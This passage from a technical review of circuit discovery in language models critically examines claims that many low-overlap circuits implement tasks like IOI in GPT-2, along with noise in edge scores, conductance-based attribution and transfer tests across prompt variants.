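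The paper presents this as evidence against what it calls the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism carries out each function of a model. It still treats a discovered circuit as causally relevant, but as one of many that a search could have returned. The circuits are different sets of edges, but the paper's own numbers give some reason to doubt that they are different mechanisms.

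### A penalty for reusing edges

The search extends DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. DiscoGP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, as Edge Pruning does, but it sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Yu and colleagues do this because they think a circuit is rarely worth finding if it cannot work by itself. They call a circuit that works by itself a *sheaf*.

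To find a second circuit, the researchers added a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The search minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}},$$

where each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts:

- Fidelity is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the model's own answer.
- Sparsity is low when the circuit keeps few edges.
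- Completeness is low when the rest of the model, without the circuit, can only guess.
- Overlap is low when the circuit avoids edges that earlier circuits used.

If $R$ is the set of edges already used, $E$ the set of all edges, and $l_e$ the trainable number that controls edge $e$, the last term is

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $l_e$ into a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty grows with the expected number of reused edges.

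| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| IOI accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. An answer counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the other name. The researchers kept only prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly, so we cannot tell from these scores whether the circuits also make GPT-2's mistakes.

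The same search found pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and for the Python documentation task. This table gives some of the results, along with the overlap between two circuits found without the penalty by changing only the random starting point.

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a bottle to": Mary or John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
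| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing": herself or himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number agreement | "Ruth wasn't discussing": herself or themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Noun agreement | "This woman sees these": eyes or eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Documentation | The next variable name | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

The last column matters for anyone who checks a circuit by running the search twice. With the penalty, the search found equally accurate circuits that had much less in common. An overlap of about 20% between two runs therefore doesn't show that the method is converging, even though it is far above chance.

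The IOI circuits differ much less in their nodes than in their edges, so they mostly connect the same parts of the model in different ways. Circuit A uses 68% of the graph's nodes, circuit B uses 73%, and their node overlap is 64%.

### Twenty circuits for each task

The researchers then ran the search 20 times per task, with and without the penalty. For IOI, they obtained:

| Search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one circuit |
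|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

The pattern was similar on the other tasks, where between 9 and 50 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. It also held in Pythia-160M, another small model, although the circuits there were larger and less accurate, averaging about 80% on IOI.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. But some shrinkage is inevitable, because adding another circuit can only remove edges from the intersection and add edges to the union. Whether the intersection keeps shrinking is more informative. With the penalty, it fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth circuit and stayed there for the remaining four.

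### Other search methods

The paper also tested three methods from earlier sections, to check whether the variety was peculiar to DiscoGP.

ACDC can visit the heads within a layer in any order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) had already described ACDC's visiting order as an important setting. When the researchers changed only the order of the heads, ACDC returned different IOI circuits at the same threshold. With resampling, the circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 174, so about half of a typical circuit appeared every time. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges and shared only 302. Average accuracy was 91% with resampling and 87.5% with zero ablation.

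EAP is deterministic, so the researchers varied the names in the IOI prompts and kept the templates. The task stayed the same, but the top-k circuits changed, and their average overlap fell as $k$ grew. This is probably because a few edges score clearly higher than the rest, while many lower-ranked edges have nearly equal scores. Small changes in the prompts can then reorder the edges near the cutoff.

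This is better evidence that top-k selection is unstable than that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for IOI. EAP's circuits performed poorly on the task. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, an EAP circuit with 3.5% of the edges got 58% of IOI prompts right, when guessing would get 50%. Two inaccurate circuits can differ just because different edges were scored wrongly in each.

The objective used in Edge Pruning affects how different the recovered circuits can be. With the usual objective, which matches the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 34%. When the researchers rewarded only the correct answer, the minimum overlap fell to 6.4%. On the documentation task, the same change lowered it from 34.4% to 10.9%.

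The paper argues that matching the whole distribution retains edges unrelated to the task, which makes the search look more stable than it is. That may be so, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a stricter test rules out more circuits. A circuit can pass the looser test by ranking "Mary" above "John", even if its predictions for the rest of the vocabulary are completely wrong. Many of the alternatives may therefore exist because the looser test is so easy to pass, although even the stricter test left more than one circuit.

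### Are the circuits independent?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the 4.1% overlap as close to what chance would produce. The edge counts allow a direct check. If we picked 1,158 and 1,289 edges at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491, we would expect them to share

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46$$

edges. The two circuits share 96, about twice as many, despite a penalty designed to keep them apart. Without the penalty, the first two of the 20 IOI circuits share 292 edges, and chance predicts 27.

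The 20-circuit experiment is much further from what chance would produce. Twenty random sets of the same sizes would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, but the random-start circuits share 20. Random sets would also cover about 15,000 edges in total, while the random-start circuits cover only 6,560, about a fifth of the graph. The circuits are clearly related, but this does not prove that GPT-2 has a core specific to IOI, because some edges may be useful for almost any task.

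The 11 edges common to all 20 penalised circuits achieve over 90% accuracy on their own, so the other 918 edges in an average circuit add less than 10 percentage points. Overlap scores count every edge equally, so two circuits can have a very low overlap even if they rely on the same few edges for most of their accuracy. The paper's appendix makes a similar point, describing the shared edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components" and suggesting that some of the others may be noise.

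The accuracy of the rest of the model after A is removed also suggests that A and B are not independent mechanisms. If they were, B should still be able to do the task. Removing A takes only the 96 shared edges out of B and leaves 93% of B in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%. Either B depends on the shared edges, or other parts of the damaged model interfere with it. The completeness term may have encouraged this outcome, because it rewards a circuit whose removal disables the model, including any other ways the model has of doing the task.

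The paper also argues that its circuits, unlike backup components, are all active during normal operation. Its main experiments cannot establish this, because they run each circuit with everything else set to zero. A component can behave quite differently under those conditions, and the paper's smallest circuit probably does.

### Three edges through a head that opposes the answer

Starting from the 11 shared edges, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They found one with three edges, which gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right:

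$$\text{input} \to \text{MLP 0} \to \text{head 10.7 (value)} \to \text{output}.$$

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this behaviour in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. This stops the model from repeating words too readily. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

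The paper does not explain how a circuit that consists of little more than this head can favour "Mary", but the wiring suggests a reason. The circuit includes the head's value input but leaves out its query and key inputs, which determine where the head attends. With those inputs set to zero, every position gets the same attention score, so the head attends evenly to the whole prompt and suppresses every word in it. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" should receive roughly twice the suppression, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

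McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the head's weights supports the suppression step. They followed the same route, from MLP 0 through the head's values to the output, and found that for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a word put that word among the ten whose logits fell most. The even attention is inferred from the missing edges, and nobody appears to have tested it on this circuit. One test would be to mention "Mary" a second time early in the prompt. If attention is even, this should remove the circuit's preference.

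If the explanation is right, the three-edge circuit solves IOI by counting names, using a head that works against the right answer in the intact model. Its 86.7% accuracy would then come from a computation that the ablation created.

The three edges also appear in all 20 of the larger circuits that were penalised. Removing them lowers those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. A search barred from using the three edges found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Circuits A and B both score 100%, so they probably use the same route.

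The researchers then avoided the three edges by splitting IOI according to the order of the names. They searched separately on prompts like "Mary and John … John" and prompts like "John and Mary … John", again without those edges, and found accurate circuits for each. They conclude that the edges look indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

Splitting the task makes it much easier, though. The answer is always the first name in one group and the second name in the other, so a circuit can succeed using position alone. The mixed task requires information about which name repeats, and the three-edge route would supply it. The split experiment therefore does not show that GPT-2 can do the whole of IOI without this route.

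### A puzzling result from removing the edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also concludes that none of the three edges is individually indispensable. For this, the researchers removed them from the full model and left everything else in place:

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
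| MLP 0 → head 10.7 and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
| Input → MLP 0 and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper says that removing any one edge "within the three-edge sheaf" leaves performance essentially unchanged, but the table reports results for the full model. Within the three-edge circuit, each edge is indispensable because the edges form a single chain, and removing any of them disconnects the input from the output.

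The results for pairs are hard to explain because the two edges lie in series, while this pattern is what two interchangeable edges would produce, as in an OR gate. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head can affect the logits only through later components. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss goes directly to the output, so also removing the edge from MLP 0 to the head should make little further difference. The table instead shows a drop from 99.8% to 31.6%.

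A strong interaction involving later components could produce such a drop, but removing only the edge from MLP 0 to the head alters the same indirect routes and causes almost no drop. The first row of the single removals is also surprising, because Wang and colleagues found that IOI performance held up after removing any single MLP block except the first, and without the edge from the input, MLP 0 receives only what the heads in its own layer write. Someone should repeat these removals before using them to decide which edges matter.

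### Why many circuits could give the same answer

Besides its experiments, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* offers a theorem about why low-overlap circuits should exist. The core idea is that different sets of numbers can have the same total. Suppose six edges raise the right name's lead by 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.5. We can divide them into three non-overlapping pairs that each add up to 3.0.

The proof extends this idea to a whole model:

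1. Assume that each edge $e$ makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt. Collect its contributions over all prompts in a list $s_e$. Apart from a small error, a circuit's output is then a fixed reference plus the sum of $s_e$ over the edges it keeps.
2. Count the circuits. If the model has $n$ edges, there are $\binom{n}{s}$ circuits with exactly $s$ edges.
3. Divide the possible totals into bins of width $\delta$. If the lists contain $D$ numbers each, none larger than $B$, there are at most $K = (\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ bins. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must fall into the same bin, so their totals differ by at most $\delta$ on every number.
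4. Ask for low overlap. A circuit has only so many close relatives that share most of its edges. If a bin contains more circuits than that, at least two of them have a low overlap.
5. Use the decision margin. If the top answer's logit leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, shifting every logit by less than $\gamma/2$ cannot change the answer.

The argument is useful as an intuition, but its assumptions are stronger than the paper's word "mild" suggests. It leaves out the normalisation layers and treats the effects of edges as additive, even though a typical circuit drops at least 96% of the model's edges. Additivity can fail badly under large ablations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating 26 of them.

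There is also a gap between the third step and the fifth. Two circuits in the same bin are guaranteed to have outputs similar to each other, but both could differ from the full model in the same way. Their closeness to the full model, which the proof also claims, comes from a separate assumption that the logits of every circuit considered are within a small distance of the model's. With a large enough margin, that assumption already makes the circuits faithful, so the counting explains only why two of them might have similar outputs and few shared edges.

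The counting condition is also hard to meet. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose we record only the two names' logits on each prompt and divide each logit's range into only 11 bins, which makes a match easier to guarantee. With more than about 930 prompts, there are still more bins than circuits, and the theorem no longer guarantees a match. The proof uses a coarser graph in which each head or MLP block counts as one edge, giving 156 edges in GPT-2 small. For that graph, the guarantee fails after about two dozen prompts. Low-overlap circuits may still exist with more prompts, but the theorem does not show that they must.

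### Disjoint groups of neurons that flip an answer

Yavuz did not need such a guarantee because he chose small groups of neurons and tested every subset. He used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify the main character, Simba, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz calls the intermediate answer the *bridge*.

He started with an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a much larger model answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" as the likely answer, so the group clearly mattered. But the example didn't show whether all 18 were needed or whether other neurons could have had the same effect.

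For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons by combining measured effects with gradient estimates, as in his study of capital cities. He then replaced these neurons' values with the ones they took when the model was given only the first step of the question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer *flips* if the model then gives the bridge (the answer to that first step) a higher logit than the correct answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he tested them all. He used questions that each model could answer unaided.

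| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The last row counts the cases in which two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Qwen's subsets for the Lion King question overlap more than these totals might suggest, because the four smallest subsets that Yavuz checked by generating text all contained the same two neurons.

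Disjoint subsets were more common when the correct answer had a small logit lead over the bridge. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and describes the comparison as exploratory.

We would expect this pattern if the neurons' effects roughly add up, and in Yavuz's data they mostly did. Only about 1% of neuron pairs had an interaction above his threshold, though the limited numerical precision could have hidden smaller ones. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two disjoint groups of five can each do it. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six.

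This kind of multiplicity can arise without backups or self-repair, because many small contributions push in the same direction and several combinations of them are enough to cross the threshold. The confident cases may also look more unique than they are, because Yavuz searched only among 12 neurons. A subset that needs more than six of those neurons cannot have a disjoint alternative of the same size among them, but there could be others elsewhere in the model.

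Yavuz's subsets also show something different from the circuits in GPT-2 small. They can overturn an answer, but two ways to overturn it need not be two ways in which the model computes it. Some of the subsets may work mainly by disruption. When Yavuz patched the same 12 neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the correct answer's lead over the bridge typically still fell by 85% to 92%. Values from the matching first step typically reduced the lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, so the content of the patch matters too.

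## Circuits that change with the prompts, and whether the mechanism changes too

The low-overlap circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* came from a search with a penalty for reusing edges, but circuits also differ without one. If researchers run the same method twice on slightly different prompts, it often returns different edges. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Noise: a finite sample of prompts gives imprecise scores, so edges near the cutoff move in and out of the circuit.
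- Different mechanisms: the model processes the two sets of prompts differently, and the circuits reflect this.
- Equivalent subgraphs: several sets of edges reproduce the behaviour equally well, and the method happens to keep one of them.

The overlap between two circuits can be equally low in all three cases, so overlap alone does not show whether the model's computation has changed.

### Noise in the scores

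*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The quantity being estimated is each edge's average effect over all prompts of a given kind, but researchers measure it on only a few of them. The effect varies a great deal between prompts, even with exact patching. In GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often about half its mean. With EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

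Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but only with the square root of their number. Top-k selection can then turn a small remaining error into a different circuit. Here are four edges with invented scores, where the circuit keeps the top three:

| Edge | Average over all prompts | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.880 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.420 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
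| D | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.104 |

Sample 1 gives a circuit with edges A, B and C, while sample 2 gives A, B and D. The circuits share two of four edges, an overlap of 0.5, even though C and D have similar scores and contribute little. If the standard deviation of each score equals its mean and the scores of C and D vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts ranks C and D in the wrong order about 44% of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would require about 13,000 prompts.

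To measure the effect on real circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and reran the EAP-IG search on each. They did this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Averages for each task and model ranged from 0.33 for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama to 1.00 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

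Overlap was higher when they generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They suggest the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompts.

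Changing the method's settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of EAP-IG returned circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge (an overlap of 0.071). However, both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so they may differ only because of errors in both.

Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits do not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since better estimates might remove some of the variation. They recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum. Of the eight model–task combinations in their bootstrap average, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that minimum.

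Coarser circuits, made of whole components, can look more stable. *CircuitKIT* reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for such circuits across twelve combinations of model and task, but with only three random seeds each. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples.

### A score that follows the edge's own changes

Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG estimates the scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace its formula with one based on *conductance*. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ equal steps. Let $a_k$ be one number carried by an edge after $k$ steps, and $g_k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. The two scores are

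$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while conductance weights each one by how far the edge's value moved during that step. The difference matters when a value hardly changes for most of the path and then changes quickly.

Suppose the output is $Y = 3r + 4w^2$. As the input moves from corrupted ($t=0$) to clean ($t=1$), the two edges carry $r = t$ and $w = t^3$. With many small steps, the scores are:

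| Edge | Exact patching | EAP-IG | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $w$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |

EAP-IG misranks the edges. The gradient for $w$ is $8w$, which stays small until late in the path, when $w$ changes most. Averaging over the whole path gives too much weight to the early gradients.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate terms like these, while integrated gradients can fail. The proof does not cover edges that interact, so conductance cannot solve the problem of redundant components.

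Wu and colleagues also tested stability on the same three tasks, in four models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and were similarly faithful. They attribute the gain to a more accurate ranking, though the overlap figures do not test that explanation directly.

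### Sentences that need different circuits

They kept the sentence templates separate in that experiment because changing the template changes the circuit much more than resampling does. They showed this by scoring 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small individually and building a circuit for each. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

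The templates suggest a reason. In "The key from the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", so the model has to carry information from an earlier word to the end of the prompt. In "The keys that the guard", the verb must agree with "guard", which is already the last word. An English speaker applies the same rule to both, but the model may not need the same attention heads. If this explains the two groups, the circuits differ because the model computes agreement differently in each group.

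Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This would also make edits less predictable. In one example, they patched a circuit that came from a different sentence. This should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Their main evidence is still the scores and the overlap. Noise does not easily explain very low overlap between groups alongside much higher overlap within them. But this pattern could also arise if two sets of edges were equivalent and the template consistently influenced which one was selected. Running each group's circuit on the other group's sentences would test this directly.

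Training coding models with fewer nonzero weights did not clearly help. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few parts for unrelated purposes.

### When one prompt gets an enormous score

Another kind of variation has little to do with which edges a method selects. Wu and colleagues found one agreement prompt on which a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. With more edges, the figure rose to about 80. They define unfaithfulness as

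$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_N}\right|,$$

where $Q_N$ is how much the full model's output changes between the corrupted and clean prompt, and $Q_C$ is the change with the circuit alone.

The likely cause is a denominator close to zero, as with the extreme IOI scores that Miller and colleagues reported. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20. If they change by 0.80 and 0.50, the error is larger, but $U$ is only 0.375. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores came mostly from prompts with a small $Q_N$, even though the unnormalised errors on those prompts tended to be smaller.

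These prompts also score badly for another reason. When the model responds strongly, the scores of the most important edges rise much more than the rest, which Wu and colleagues call *selective contribution scaling*. When it responds weakly, the many small edges make up a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. The evidence for this explanation is a chain of correlations, but the effect of the small denominator follows directly from the formula.

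### How averaging merges two mechanisms

If a model uses different edges on different prompts, averaging the scores across prompts can hide the difference. Here are invented scores for five edges in a model that uses P and Q on one type of prompt, R and S on another, and T a little on both.

| Edge | Type 1 prompts | Type 2 prompts | Average, half of each | Average, 90% type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
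| P, Q (each) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7.2 |
| R, S (each) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With equal numbers of each prompt type, the top four edges are P, Q, R and S. The model never uses all four on the same prompt, but they look like one mechanism with four parts. With 90% type 1 prompts, the top three edges are P, Q and T, and the selected circuit no longer includes the mechanism for the other prompts.

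In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced such a merger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing simple addition with *entity binding*, in which the model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what box D contains. They then ran each circuit on both tasks.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) describes a *transfer test*, which checks whether the edges found for task B are enough to do task A. Researchers take only the list of edges from B's circuit. On a prompt from A, they give the listed edges their clean values and all other edges their corrupted values, with both sets of values coming from A.

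| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges. Neither single-task circuit works on the other task. The merged circuit works on both, and its faithfulness doesn't show that it is merged. In the merged circuit, 28% of the edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

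Rai and colleagues tested whether prompts within a single task can differ as much as these two tasks do, which nobody would mix by accident. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They then found a circuit for each variant and compared 136 pairs across three models. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded their bootstrap estimate of the noise.

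| Which circuits work on the other variant | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and a little more. Some one-way failures are large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth entity.

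Measuring overlap would have been a poor substitute for running the circuits, because the median overlap is almost the same whether both circuits transfer or only one does.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and finding a circuit for each. Their version, DCD-Cluster, uses the edge scores themselves:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
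2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

The algorithm perfectly separated mixtures of different tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those seven, the circuits found from its groups clearly worked on different variants, while a random split of the same prompts gave a visible boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers had told the algorithm how many groups to look for within each task, which someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

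A model's behaviour can give independent evidence that a difference between circuits is real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 types of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each number. The rankings formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. This is a correlation, but noise in the edge scores would not produce a matching gap in accuracy.

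A change in wording does not always change the circuit. Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" had relatively high overlap and similar transfer results.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the clearest case of circuits that differ without an apparent change of mechanism. In their copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten more unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The rule is always the same, so they could change how common the words were without changing the task.

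They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

Based only on circuit structure, the models seem to process rare words differently from common ones. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words are also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, they keep 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

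To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If those edges served a mechanism specific to that band, they should help mainly there.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
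|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The band-specific edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own, while adding the same number of random edges gained at most 0.03. Most of the structural difference between bands also appeared between repeated runs on the same band, and about nine in ten band-specific edges turned up in only one of three runs.

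Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. We would expect this from OR gates, since each circuit can keep a different one of the interchangeable edges.

Circuits from different frequency bands were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of five models, which fits their explanation.

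The small advantage on a circuit's own band, 0.016 to 0.029, also needs explaining. It disappeared with zero ablation, but accuracy in the larger models then collapsed, leaving little to measure. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, although the gap in Pythia-1.4B was larger, at 0.048. The results are stronger evidence against a large difference between bands than against a small one.

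The study also shows that top-k selection can do poorly on a simple task. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits scored between 2% and 15% when they were the same size as ACDC's, and they needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy.

### Swapping the values inside

Transfer tests change which edges the model can use. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried keeping every edge and swapping the model's internal values. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

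The swap is weaker evidence than it sounds because it worked best late in the network, at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M. By then the residual stream may already hold the answer, which would transfer however the model computed it. The swap therefore shows that both bands end with the answer in a compatible form. Swapping an intermediate value, such as the signal that matches the repeated words, would reveal more about how the model computes the answer.

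### Would the tests notice a real difference?

A test that never finds separate mechanisms would also produce these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built models with two known mechanisms by training ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant the model should find the earlier occurrence of a given token and copy what followed it, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised.

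Seven models learned both rules, and the researchers then checked these models for separate mechanisms without circuit search. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers ran their full procedure on these six.

| | Same rule, repeated runs | Different rules |
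|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other run's prompts | 99.9% of the original | 57.7% |

The circuits' sizes alone would produce an expected overlap of 0.141. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, unlike edges specific to one word-frequency band. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist. This was an easy case, though, because the researchers kept only models in which the two rules used clearly different parts. Mechanisms in a pretrained model may share most of their components and be much harder to tell apart.

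ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If two bands used the same edge at different token positions, the transfer test could miss the difference.

### Edges that the search did not select

Transfer tests are informative only if researchers run the circuit they found. Many studies use *source-level* evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges. If a search selects two of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps the other 98 as well.

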